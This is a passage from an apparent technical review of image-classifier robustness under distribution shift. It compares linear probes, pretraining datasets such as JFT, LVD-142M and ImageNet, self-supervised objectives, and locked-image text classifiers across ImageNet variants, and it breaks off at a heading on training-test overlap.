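Compared with zero-shot classification, a linear probe raises OpenCLIP's accuracy by 6.1 points on ImageNet but lowers it by 4.3 on ImageNet-R, 2.5 on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.5 on ImageNet-A. The probe also lowers ρ on ImageNetV2 from 4.7 to 0.3. When OpenCLIP classifies zero-shot instead, DINOv2's 12-point lead on ImageNet-A shrinks to 6.6 points, and its deficit on ImageNet-R grows from 9.0 to 13.3. The linear-probe comparison therefore reflects the probe's effect on OpenCLIP as well as differences between the two models' features.

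The way researchers choose a probe also favours ImageNet. Oquab and colleagues tried 52 combinations of learning rate and input features for each network and kept the one with the highest accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which are also the ordinary test set here. Siméoni and colleagues likewise chose their settings by validation accuracy. Some probes with similar ImageNet scores may do better under shift, but this procedure does not select for them.

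Linear probes don't measure a self-supervised network's robustness before ImageNet's labels are used. At that stage, DINOv3 might have a 5-point advantage on ImageNetV2, as CLIP and the JFT networks did, or none at all. A linear probe gives a ρ near zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

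## Controlled training runs that vary the images or the objective

Released models differ in their images, objectives, sizes and training schedules, so ranking them can't show what causes their robustness. A controlled run changes one of these factors and keeps the rest the same. If the data-diversity explanation is right, robustness in these runs should change a lot with the images and little with the objective.

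More varied images gave better features in some runs and worse ones in others. Differences in ImageNet accuracy and in the readout explain a good part of this inconsistency.

### Selected and random web images in DINOv2

Oquab and colleagues trained their largest network, ViT-g, on four sets of images with the DINOv2 objective. Every run had the same number of steps, fewer than the final model's, and skipped the final high-resolution phase. One set contained random web images from the same source as LVD-142M, DINOv2's selected training set, and was the same size. They evaluated each network with a linear probe. The experiment included only one of the five shifted test sets, ImageNet-A. The table also includes iNaturalist (photographs of species) and Places205 (scenes), neither of which guided the selection of LVD-142M.

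| Training images | Millions | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 14 | 85.9 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 67.0 |
| Full ImageNet without the 1,000 standard classes | about 13 | 85.3 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 66.5 |
| Random web images | 142 | 83.3 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 |
| LVD-142M | 142 | 85.8 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 67.6 |

Selecting the images raises ImageNet-A accuracy by 14.5 points, but the network's higher ImageNet accuracy could account for the whole gain. The network trained on selected images is 2.5 points better on ImageNet, and small differences on ImageNet accompany large ones on ImageNet-A. At the baseline's rate of at least 8 ImageNet-A points per ImageNet point, a 2.5-point improvement would predict a gain of at least 20. DINOv2's smaller models give a lower rate, about 6.4 points per point between ViT-S and ViT-B, which still predicts a gain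 of 16.

So the network trained on random web images loses no more accuracy on ImageNet-A than its lower ImageNet score would predict. Both rates are rough when extrapolated this far from the models used to estimate them. Still, the experiment shows that selecting the training images produced a better classifier, and it gives no sign that selection raised effective robustness.

Training on more varied images than the full ImageNet contains also helped little. Using LVD-142M, which has ten times as many images, raised the ImageNet-A score by 0.4 points. Oquab and colleagues emphasise the gains in areas that the full ImageNet covers less well, and found that larger networks benefit more from LVD-142M than smaller ones.

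The second row of the table helps show whether DINOv2 does well because it was pretrained on ImageNet's images. Removing every image of the 1,000 standard classes from pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 3.2 points on ImageNet-A. A network can evidently score 70% on ImageNet-A without pretraining on the photographs that ImageNet's builders collected for those classes. This does not test the ImageNet-avoidance explanation, though, because the linear probe was still trained on ImageNet's labels.

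### JFT images in RELICv2

Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets*, trained a ResNet-50 with the self-supervised method RELICv2, once on ImageNet and three times on JFT-300M. Surprisingly, the JFT features did worse than the ImageNet features on every shifted test set.

RELICv2 uses the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP, but like SimCLR it matches altered views of the same image and distinguishes them from a few other images in the batch. It adds a penalty that grows when different views of an image produce different patterns of similarity to the other images. It also replaces the background of some views with plain grey, using a separate network that locates the main object without labels.

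All four networks below have a linear probe. The table gives the length of the JFT runs in ImageNet epochs of about 1.28 million images each, so 5,000 epochs are 6.4 billion samples, or about 21 passes through JFT. The last column uses the ImageNetV2 baseline that Andreassen and colleagues published.

| Pretraining images | Epochs | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ρ on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
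| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| JFT-300M | 1,000 | 70.3 | 57.6 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| JFT-300M | 3,000 | 71.1 | 58.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.2 |
| JFT-300M | 5,000 | 71.4 | 59.1 | 20.3 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 0.3 |

Tomasev and colleagues do not find this entirely surprising. The shifted sets were built in relation to ImageNet, so they may differ more from JFT than from ImageNet, and the researchers suggest that features learned from JFT perform worse as a result.

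The JFT features are 5.7 points worse on ImageNet itself, even after five times as many training samples. On ImageNetV2 they are 6.2 points worse, almost exactly what the baseline predicts, and ρ does not fall. No published baseline for the other test sets suits these networks, but two other self-supervised ResNet-50s in the study, SimCLR and BYOL, can stand in for one. Both were trained on ImageNet, where they score 69.3% and 74.3%. A straight line between them predicts that a network with the JFT model's ImageNet accuracy would score 20.3% on ImageNet-R and 18.1% on ObjectNet. The JFT model scores 20.3% and 20.9%.

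Pretraining on JFT therefore produced a worse ImageNet classifier that was about as robust as others of its accuracy. This result does not refute the data-diversity explanation, as it first appeared to, but it gives the explanation little support. JFT has over 200 times as many images as ImageNet, and that advantage should appear on ImageNet-R if anywhere. A much larger JFT network, the ViT-H/14 that Wortsman and colleagues tested, did very well on renditions, so JFT probably contains images that help with them. Either the small ResNet-50 could not learn as much from those images, or JFT's labels contributed a good deal to the larger network's performance.

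The ImageNet-Sketch results deserve little weight. Accuracy varies between 5.4% and 8.7% across the three JFT runs with no relation to their length, and even the study's supervised ResNet-50 reaches only 6.1%.

### The readout can reverse the ranking

A second experiment with JFT shows how much depends on the readout. Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*, introduced a self-supervised method called CAN, which combines three tasks. The network sees two views of an image with half the patches hidden and some noise added to the rest. It has to match the two views to each other, fill in the hidden patches, and predict the noise in the visible ones:

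$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAN}} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1$$

The first task on its own is essentially SimCLR, and the second is the masked autoencoder (MAE). Mishra and colleagues trained a ViT-L with each of the three methods on ImageNet and on JFT-300M. The ImageNet runs lasted 800 epochs, and the JFT runs lasted the equivalent of 5,000. The accuracies below are on ordinary ImageNet.

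| Method | ImageNet images, linear probe | JFT images, linear probe | ImageNet images, fine-tuned | JFT images, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 76.2 | 75.4 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| SimCLR | 73.9 | 73.4 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| MAE | 71.4 | 64.1 | 83.7 | 85.4 |

With a linear probe, JFT pretraining is worse for all three methods. With fine-tuning it is better for all three, by 1.4 to 2.1 points. (The MAE scores come from Mishra and colleagues' own implementation; for ImageNet pretraining, the original MAE work reports 73.5% and 84.9%.)

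The longer JFT runs may explain some of the improvement after fine-tuning, but their linear-probe accuracy was still lower than with ImageNet images. When both runs last 800 epochs, CAN's linear-probe accuracy is 72.8% with JFT images and 76.2% with ImageNet images.

A linear probe can only reweight the features a network learned in pretraining, so its result does not show that the network learned less from JFT. A network pretrained on JFT may have learned much that is useful for ImageNet in a form that a linear classifier cannot use but fine-tuning can rearrange. MAE is the extreme case, rising from 64.1% with a linear probe to 85.4% with fine-tuning.

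To test robustness, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT-L models on ImageNet and evaluated them on test sets including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. CAN beat SimCLR and MAE in nearly every case, with either source of pretraining images. However, they present these results as charts without listing the accuracies. CAN also leads on ImageNet itself after JFT pretraining, so its advantage under shift may just follow from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

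They also compared a smaller CAN model, pretrained on JFT, with a ViT-B trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels, and found CAN considerably more robust. They note that the two models differ in both training method and images. The comparison shows that pretraining on a large collection is useful in practice, but not whether the method or the images made CAN more robust.

### Why varied images can produce worse features

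Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021), in *Divide and Contrast*, found a large gap in quality between features learned from ImageNet and from less curated collections such as the Flickr set YFCC. One reason they suggest is that the other images in a batch become less useful for the contrastive task when the collection is more diverse and a few kinds of image dominate. For example, picking out a terrier from a batch with several other dogs requires attention to the details of dogs, but almost any rough description of a dog is enough if the rest of the batch is beaches, screenshots and plates of food.

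Divide and Contrast alternates ordinary contrastive learning with clustering, so that the network also has to tell similar images apart. With a ResNet-50 trained on JFT, it reaches 70.7% on ImageNet under a linear probe, compared with 67.9% for BYOL after a slightly longer run. Both methods use the same images, so the gain comes from the method. Divide and Contrast takes a lot of compute because it trains ten expert networks, each as large as the final one, and then distills them into a single model.

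Poor contrasts cannot fully explain why pretraining on JFT gives lower accuracy than pretraining on ImageNet. MAE never compares one image with another, but its linear-probe accuracy drops the most with JFT. BYOL also needs no contrasting images, and it scores 67.9% after pretraining on JFT and 74.3% after pretraining on ImageNet.

An uneven mixture of subjects may harm a wider range of methods. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo et al., 2024) tested this by resampling ImageNet so that class sizes followed a power law, training self-supervised features on the resampled data, and measuring their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet with a linear classifier. A larger exponent α makes the class sizes more unequal. The values in the middle column below are calculated by assuming that class size is proportional to class rank raised to the power −α.

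| Exponent α | Share of images in the largest class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 82.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 79.0 |
| 1 | 13% | 74.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 57.0 |

The images all come from ImageNet, so the drop cannot come from unfamiliar subjects or low-quality web pages. Imbalance also leaves fewer distinct pictures of the rare classes, which probably makes the drop larger. A network trained on images of many subjects can still learn mostly about a few of them. In this literature, "diverse" sometimes refers to the number of kinds of image and sometimes to how evenly they are represented. A random sample of the web may contain many kinds of image but represent them very unevenly.

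An unlabelled collection is hard to balance by taking equally many images from each k-means cluster, because most clusters cover common subjects. K-means divides images into *k* clusters by minimising the total squared distance between each image's vector and the centre of its cluster. In one web collection, 300 of 10,000 clusters consisted of pictures of websites.

K-means can merge two rare subjects into one group. Suppose 5,000 points lie on a line between 0.9 and 1.1, with two more points at 2 and two at 3, and the data must be divided into three groups. A person would choose centres at 1, 2 and 3, which gives a total squared distance of 16.7. K-means lowers the total to about 5.2 (the paper gives 6.0) by splitting the 5,000 points into two groups, centred at 0.95 and 1.05, and combining the four rare points into one group centred at 2.5.

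More generally, if the images have density *p* in a space of *d* dimensions, and there are very many clusters, their centres have a density proportional to

$$p^{\,d/(d+2)}$$

This is flatter than *p* because the exponent is below 1. Vo and colleagues therefore cluster the centres, then the new centres, and so on. After *T* rounds the exponent is (*d*/(*d*+2))^*T*, which approaches zero as *T* grows, so the centres end up spread evenly. By the formula alone this would be slow, since with 1,000 dimensions the exponent is 0.998 after one round and still 0.992 after four. They speed it up by repeatedly picking only a few points near each centre and clustering again.

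For a pool of 743 million images, they use four levels of clusters, with 10 million clusters at the bottom and 10,000 at the top. They draw up to *n* images from each cluster, choosing *n* to reach the desired total. With clusters of 1,000, 100 and 10 images and a target of 210, *n* is 100, so they take 100 images from each of the two larger clusters and all 10 from the smallest.

Vo and colleagues report that features learned from data curated in this way outperform those from uncurated data and match or exceed those from manually curated data. Their experiments cover web images, satellite images and text. This fits DINOv2's result, because it shows that selection alone can make uncurated images much more useful. However, the finding concerns feature quality, and as with DINOv2, better features raise ordinary and shifted accuracy together.

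JFT's poor results could also be partly due to methods that suit ImageNet unusually well. Mishra and colleagues chose nearly all their training settings on ImageNet and reused them for JFT, changing only the learning rate and weight decay. Oquab and colleagues note that most developers of self-supervised methods used ImageNet accuracy to guide their work.

These considerations help reconcile the JFT results with SEER, where a billion random Instagram images gave better results than ImageNet on every test set under the same objective. SEER's comparison used full fine-tuning and a 693-million-parameter network, while RELICv2's used a linear probe and a ResNet-50 with about 24 million parameters. CAN shows that changing the readout can reverse the ranking even when the images stay the same. Network size probably matters too, since small networks have less capacity to represent subjects that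 ImageNet's classes don't require. Separating the effects of readout and network size would require testing a SEER-sized network with both readouts.

### Quantity, labels and diversity in supervised pretraining

Supervised training lets experimenters vary the images more precisely, because they can choose them by class. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this systematically in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They found that the quantity of pretraining images had the largest influence on robustness and their diversity had almost none, which seems to contradict the data-diversity explanation.

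The team tested robustness on iWildCam rather than on an ImageNet shift. iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species, taken by automatic cameras that wildlife researchers place in the field. The ordinary test set has pictures taken by the training cameras on other days, and the shifted one has pictures from different cameras. The team pretrained several architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets and AlexNet, and fine-tuned each on about 130,000 iWildCam images. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which weights rare and common species equally.

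On this task, networks pretrained on ImageNet lie on a clearly higher trend line than networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the pretraining images and measured how the pretrained networks' line moved.

| What they changed | What happened to robustness on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| Number of images | Fewer images lowered it; 25,000 still helped, 5,000 did not |
| Number of ImageNet labels | Slightly lower with 232 labels instead of 1,000, unchanged down to 37, lower again with 17 |
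| Subject of the classes | Only objects was as good as only animals |
| More classes or more images per class, same total | No difference |
| Subclasses within each broad class, same total | No difference between 4, 8 and 12 |
| iNaturalist instead of ImageNet | Similar |
| Fractal patterns instead of photographs | Much lower, but better than no pretraining |

Pretraining on objects such as furniture and vehicles made networks as robust at recognising wild animals as pretraining on animals did. Some of the object photographs also contain animals, but a check of 20,000 ImageNet images with multiple labels found objects and animals together in only 1.1%. The benefit of pretraining on this shift therefore does not seem to come from including pictures of animals. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently diverse set of classes teaches a network useful invariances, and that further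 diversity adds little.

Finer labels improved robustness when the images were held fixed, which supports the suspicion that JFT's many classes contribute to the robustness of JFT classifiers. Label detail had a smaller effect than data quantity, though, and even five very broad labels improved robustness somewhat.

I think this result is weaker evidence against the data-diversity explanation of CLIP's robustness than it first appears. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned several CLIP models on iWildCam, including OpenAI's, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and two ResNet-50s trained on about 15 million pairs from YFCC and LAION. All of them fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. Since CLIP has no special advantage on this test after fine-tuning, the test cannot explain CLIP's advantage on other shifts.

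The subsets also covered a narrow range of diversity. A class with four breeds of dog is less varied than one with twelve, but both contain ordinary photographs from one collection. None of the subsets added sketches or paintings, which would hardly have helped with the shift to new cameras. Models do need that kind of variety for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where varied pretraining has helped most.

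Photographs gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractals, so the kind of image does matter when the difference is large enough. The team also generated pictures of ImageNet's classes with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, using 80 prompts per class. At 150,000 images these were as good as real photographs, but at a million they began to fall behind. The generator had itself been trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, which a count of the synthetic images leaves out.

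The effect of the amount of pretraining data agrees with Andreassen and colleagues' experiment on fractions of JFT, which also reduced that data and left the task's own data unchanged.

Even the benefit of pretraining depends on the shift. Ramanujan and colleagues report that on fMoW, a satellite image dataset, pretrained networks after fine-tuning fall on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as networks trained from scratch. On DomainNet, which contains the same classes in several visual styles, pretraining changes the line for some pairs of styles but not others. They consider it an open question what these cases have in common.

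### Different objectives on the same images

Varying the objective while holding the images fixed is easier, since every new self-supervised method needs a comparison with older ones. Tomasev and colleagues' ImageNet pretraining results are the most useful here because they cover four of the five shifted test sets. All five networks below are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's training images, with a linear classifier fitted to its labels. The last column again uses the published ImageNetV2 baseline.

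| Objective | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ρ on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 76.5 | 65.1 | 24.0 | 6.1 | 26.6 | 0.6 |
| SimCLR | 69.3 | 53.2 | 18.3 | 3.9 | 14.6 | −3.3 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 62.2 | 23.0 | 8.0 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| RELIC | 74.8 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 9.1 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| RELICv2 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 0.0 |

Accuracy under shift varies between objectives by 12 points on ObjectNet and on ImageNetV2, but most of this variation follows ImageNet accuracy. SimCLR falls well below the baseline, while ρ on ImageNetV2 stays between 0.0 and 0.6 for the other objectives. The best self-supervised network beats the one trained with labels on ImageNet-Sketch and, by 0.2 points, on ImageNetV2. On the other test sets, the network trained with labels is level or slightly ahead. No objective rises clearly above the baseline, as expected under the data-diversity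 explanation, since all the networks learned from ImageNet.

RELICv2 was trained to treat a picture with and without its background as the same, so that its features would ignore the background. ObjectNet randomises backgrounds, so the method should do especially well there. It scores 25.9%, compared with 26.6% for the network trained on labels. It gains 2.1 points over the original RELIC on ObjectNet, about the same as on ImageNet. Targeting a known source of error did not make the network unusually robust on ObjectNet, although the dataset also varies rotation and viewpoint, which may limit the benefit.

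These extras did improve classification. In shorter runs of 100 epochs, adding background removal and more views raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 64.5% to 66.2%. The same changes raised the accuracy of RELIC, which also penalizes inconsistency between views, from 61.1% to 67.5%.

DINOv2 includes a similar comparison at a larger scale. Removing the loss term that pushes each image's vector away from its nearest neighbour lowers accuracy from 85.8% to 85.3% on ImageNet and from 72.8% to 70.6% on ImageNet-A. A half-point drop on ImageNet usually comes with a drop of 3 or 4 points on ImageNet-A, so the term does not seem to add any effective robustness.

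For models pre-trained on JFT, the effect of the training objective on ImageNet accuracy depends on whether the model is evaluated with a linear probe or fine-tuned. CAN, SimCLR and MAE differ by up to 11.3 points with a linear probe but by only 0.7 after fine-tuning.

None of these objectives uses captions, so the comparisons provide little evidence for or against the image-text explanation. They do weaken the broader claim that contrastive learning makes features robust regardless of what is contrasted. On ImageNet's images, contrasting images with each other gives no more effective robustness than predicting their labels, and contrastive training on JFT's images gives hardly any more than contrastive training on ImageNet's. Linear probes would still miss any advantage that disappears once a classifier is fitted to ImageNet.

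## Adding a text classifier to a frozen image model

A linear probe learns from ImageNet's labels, so it can hide how robust a network's features were beforehand. To avoid this, researchers train a new text encoder to match the output of a frozen image network, then classify pictures with prompts as CLIP does. The method works even for self-supervised networks, which have no classes of their own to map onto ImageNet's.

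### Locked-image tuning

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *LiT*, call the method locked-image tuning. They start with a trained image encoder *f* and freeze ("lock") its weights. They then feed in batches of image-caption pairs. The frozen encoder turns each image *x* into a vector, and a text encoder *g* turns each caption *t* into another. The loss is CLIP's contrastive loss, but training can reduce it only by changing the text encoder's weights φ:

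$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_B);\ g_{\phi}(t_1),\dots,g_{\phi}(t_B)\big)$$

The classifier can only draw distinctions that already exist in the frozen features. If the image model *f* gives the same vector to a sketch of a lion and a sketch of a tiger, the classifier can't tell them apart with any text encoder. Because the image vectors never change, one can compute each of them once and then train the text encoder without loading the image model.

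LiT therefore tests features that contrastive image-text training has not shaped, provided the image encoder was trained without captions. It also needs no classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels. LiT still trains the text encoder contrastively on image-text pairs, and the largest run used 18 billion pairs, counting repeats, from a collection of 4 billion.

### Locked and unlocked image encoders

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether training the image encoder on the captions helped. They compared a locked encoder pretrained on JFT labels, an unlocked one with the same pretraining, and one trained from scratch on the image-caption pairs. The values of ρ in the last column and below use the ImageNetV2 baseline that Andreassen and colleagues published.

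| Image encoder | ImageNet | V2 | ρ on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFT pretraining, locked | 70.1 | 61.7 | 4.3 |
| JFT pretraining, unlocked | 57.2 | 50.2 | 5.7 |
| From scratch | 50.6 | 43.3 | 4.8 |

Unlocking the encoder lowers ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. Zhai and colleagues found that the unlocked network matched the image-text pairs it was trained on better but did worse on other captioned photographs. Its features also became less useful to linear classifiers trained on a few examples per class. Contrastive training had fitted the features to one collection of web images and made them less general.

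The effective robustness of the three networks differs by only 1.4 points, and the locked one has the lowest value. Locking produces a much better classifier, but training the image features on captions makes little difference to ρ on ImageNetV2. These runs were short, though, and the from-scratch network is far weaker than CLIP, so longer training might change the comparison. In very long runs, unlocked encoders sometimes overtook locked ones on image-text retrieval (finding the caption for an image, or the reverse).

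### Supervised and self-supervised starting points

LiT can use an image encoder trained without labels. Zhai and colleagues trained a text encoder on YFCC-15M for each of five ViT-B/16 networks with different pretraining. MoCo-v3 and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, are self-supervised methods, and Places is a large collection of labelled scenes. The last column gives the share of images from COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, for which the model retrieved a correct caption.

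| Pretraining | ImageNet, zero-shot | Caption retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, ImageNet images | 55.4 | 33.5 |
| DINO, ImageNet images | 55.5 | 33.4 |
| Labels, full ImageNet | 55.9 | 30.3 |
| Labels, standard ImageNet | 64.3 | 25.4 |
| Labels, Places | 28.5 | 25.1 |

The self-supervised networks perform as well as the one trained on the full ImageNet's labels. The network trained on standard ImageNet's labels scores highest on ImageNet because it had already learned those classes, and its poor retrieval results show that its features are narrow. "Zero-shot" here means only that the final classifier was not trained on ImageNet's labels, though the image encoder may have been trained on them earlier.

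That experiment did not include the shifted test sets, but another LiT model gives some evidence on them. Its image encoder, a ViT-L/16, was trained on the full ImageNet's labels, and its text encoder was trained on YFCC-15M and about 10 million other public image-text pairs. The model's ImageNet accuracy is close to CLIP's and to an ordinary ResNet-50's.

| Classifier | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | ObjectNet |
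|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 75.8 | 63.8 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| LiT, full-ImageNet encoder | 75.7 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 37.8 | 54.5 |
| CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 72.3 |

The LiT model falls between the ResNet-50 and CLIP on every shift. The ResNet-50's 0.5% on ImageNet-A reflects how the dataset's creators chose its images. CLIP leads LiT by 28.5 points on ImageNet-R and 17.8 on ObjectNet even though both models classify with prompts, so a prompt classifier is evidently not enough to match CLIP's robustness.

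The data-diversity explanation predicts a gap like this, since the full ImageNet is less diverse than CLIP's web images. But LiT's text encoder also learned from far fewer image-text pairs than CLIP's. I doubt this difference in pairs accounts for most of the gap on ImageNet-R, because its 200 classes all come from ImageNet, and a text encoder that supports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet must represent most of those class names reasonably well.

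### LiT on the largest JFT networks

The main LiT model uses ViT-g, a network with about a billion parameters that Google pretrained on its 3-billion-image version of JFT. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) later applied the method to two larger networks pretrained on JFT, ViT-e with 3.9 billion parameters and ViT-22B.

| Model, zero-shot | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | ObjectNet |
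|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| LiT-g | 85.2 | 79.8 | 94.9 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| LiT-e | 85.4 | 80.6 | 96.1 | 88.0 | 84.9 |
| LiT-22B | 85.9 | 80.9 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 87.6 |

LiT-22B is more accurate than CLIP on every test set, including by 7.1 points on ImageNet-R and 15.3 on ObjectNet. It is also 9.7 points more accurate on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2 its ρ is 4.5, below CLIP's 5.9, so it is less robust there despite its higher accuracy.

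Size explains part of the lead. ViT-22B has about 70 times as many parameters as CLIP's largest image encoder. From LiT-g to LiT-22B, accuracy rises by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 5.1 on ObjectNet and 8.3 on ImageNet-A. The two models' text encoders were trained on different collections of image-text pairs, which could also have contributed to these gains. But Dehghani and colleagues' linear probes, which use no text encoder, show similar gains of 5.5 points on ObjectNet and 6.3 on ImageNet-A between the same two image networks.

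The contribution of JFT's images is harder to isolate, because no published LiT comparison swaps JFT for another collection while keeping the network and the text stage the same. LiT's fast training is indirect evidence that JFT pretraining supplies most of what the classifier needs. LiT reached 81.7% on ImageNet after 300 million pairs, while CLIP reached 76.2% after 12.8 billion. Copies of test images in the paired data don't explain LiT's accuracy, since Zhai and colleagues removed 3.6 million near-duplicates of evaluation images from a smaller model's training pairs and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 69.9%.

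Comparing a linear probe with a text classifier on the same frozen network shows the effect of the text stage. With a linear probe, ViT-g scores 88.5% on ImageNet, 81.1% on ImageNetV2, 92.3% on ImageNet-R, 77.5% on ImageNet-A and 68.8% on ObjectNet. The text classifier is 3.3 points worse on ImageNet and 1.3 points worse on ImageNetV2, but 2.6 points better on ImageNet-R, 4.3 on ImageNet-A and 13.7 on ObjectNet. ViT-22B follows the same pattern, scoring 74.3% on ObjectNet with a linear probe.

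The features are identical in each pair, so the ObjectNet gain must come from the classifier or the test setup. The text classifiers received images 288 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the probes. A text classifier can also use a test set's own class names, while a probe must choose among ImageNet's classes. Both differences could inflate the gain.

### Text encoders for DINOv2 and DINOv3

Unlike JFT networks, which learn from class names, DINOv2 has no language supervision before the text stage begins. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) froze DINOv2's ViT-L and trained a text encoder from scratch on image-text pairs selected from a pool of 2.3 billion. They call the result dino.txt.

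Jose and colleagues departed from LiT by putting two new transformer blocks on top of the frozen network and training them together with the text encoder. They represented an image by joining the network's summary vector to the average of its patch vectors. Contrastive training can therefore change the final image representation a little, but not the 300 million parameters below the new blocks.

The blocks matter more for retrieval than for classification. Adding both blocks left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (from 79.8% to 79.7%) and raised COCO retrieval accuracy from 35.1% to 42.1%. The test did not cover the shifted sets, so the blocks might still help there.

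The choice of frozen network matters much more. In runs of equal length without the extra blocks, Jose and colleagues reached 78.8% on ImageNet with DINOv2 but only 52.3% with a masked autoencoder of the same size. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the same pairs reached 73.0%.

Siméoni and colleagues used the same method for DINOv3, freezing the ViT-L distilled from their 7-billion-parameter network and training two added transformer layers and a text encoder. All the models below are ViT-L size and divide each image into 576 patches. EVA-02-CLIP is an earlier, much smaller relative of EVA-CLIP-18B.

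| Model, zero-shot | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 | 77.5 | 72.3 |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 80.4 | 73.8 | 93.2 | 82.9 | 78.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | – | 95.7 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| PE (Perception Encoder) | 83.5 | – | 95.2 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| DINOv2 with text | 81.6 | 75.9 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 74.5 |
| DINOv3 with text | 82.3 | – | 93.0 | 85.4 | 80.5 |

The ImageNetV2 scores come from Jose and colleagues, whose comparison does not include the three models marked with a dash.

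DINOv2's ρ on ImageNetV2 is 5.1 with the text classifier, within the 4.0 to 6.2 range of the six CLIP-type models that Jose and colleagues list for comparison. With a linear probe, DINOv2's ViT-L has a ρ of only 1.0. Its features can therefore support a CLIP-sized advantage on ImageNetV2, but most of it is lost with the probe. On ImageNet-A with 224-pixel images, the text classifier scores 80.0% and the probe scores 71.3%, even though the text classifier is 4.9 points worse on ImageNet.

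This result also narrows the explanation that robustness comes from avoiding ImageNet. Almost four fifths of DINOv2's training images came from ImageNet or resembled it, yet the advantage on ImageNetV2 remained. Training on ImageNet's photographs does not seem to remove the advantage, but fitting a classifier to their labels does.

DINOv3 with text beats the original CLIP on all four test sets for which both have scores. It is slightly ahead of SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A but trails it by 2.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.9 on ObjectNet, and it trails PE on every test set. DINOv3's deficit on ObjectNet appears only with the text classifier. With linear probes, the three ViT-L networks are almost level there, at 74.8% for DINOv3, 75.0% for SigLIP 2 and 74.9% for PE.

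A weaker text encoder could be the cause. Jose and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder did 4.2% better than theirs on average on text-only tasks. They suspect that freezing the image network limits the text encoder. Their final run also processed only about 3.2 billion pairs, while SigLIP 2 and PE each trained on more than 40 billion. Alternatively, the image-text models may have better features for ObjectNet, and the probe may not show the difference.

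Small accuracy gaps on ObjectNet deserve caution because different groups can get different results for the same model. Jose and colleagues measured 74.0% for the original SigLIP, while its developers reported 81.0%, even though the two groups' ImageNet results matched.

### Language or varied images in the text stage

The DINOv2 result shows that features learned without captions or labels can support robust zero-shot classification. Language may still contribute, because the classifier's weights come from a text encoder trained on captions.

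It also does not show that language makes the text classifier more robust than a probe, because the text encoder learns from billions of varied web images, while the probe is trained only on ImageNet photographs. A classifier fitted to frozen features from many kinds of picture might be robust whether its targets were captions or plain labels. JFT networks support this view on ImageNetV2, where they have a ρ of 5 to 6 points using a label map and no text encoder.

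No equivalent test exists for DINOv2. One could fit a linear classifier to its frozen features using labels from a large, varied dataset other than ImageNet, then map the classes to ImageNet's. If that classifier matched dino.txt under shift, the text stage's advantage over a probe would not require captions. If it did much worse on the same images, captions would be contributing something that labels do not.

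## Checks on training-test overlap, the baseline and the test sets

The comparisons so far assume that the models were not trained on images like those in the shifted test sets, and that ImageNet is a fair baseline for every model. Both assumptions are doubtful for a network trained on hundreds of millions of web or Instagram pictures. ImageNet-Sketch is hardly a distribution shift for a network that has trained on many thousands of sketches, however high the network's ρ on that test set.

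### Training images that resemble the test images

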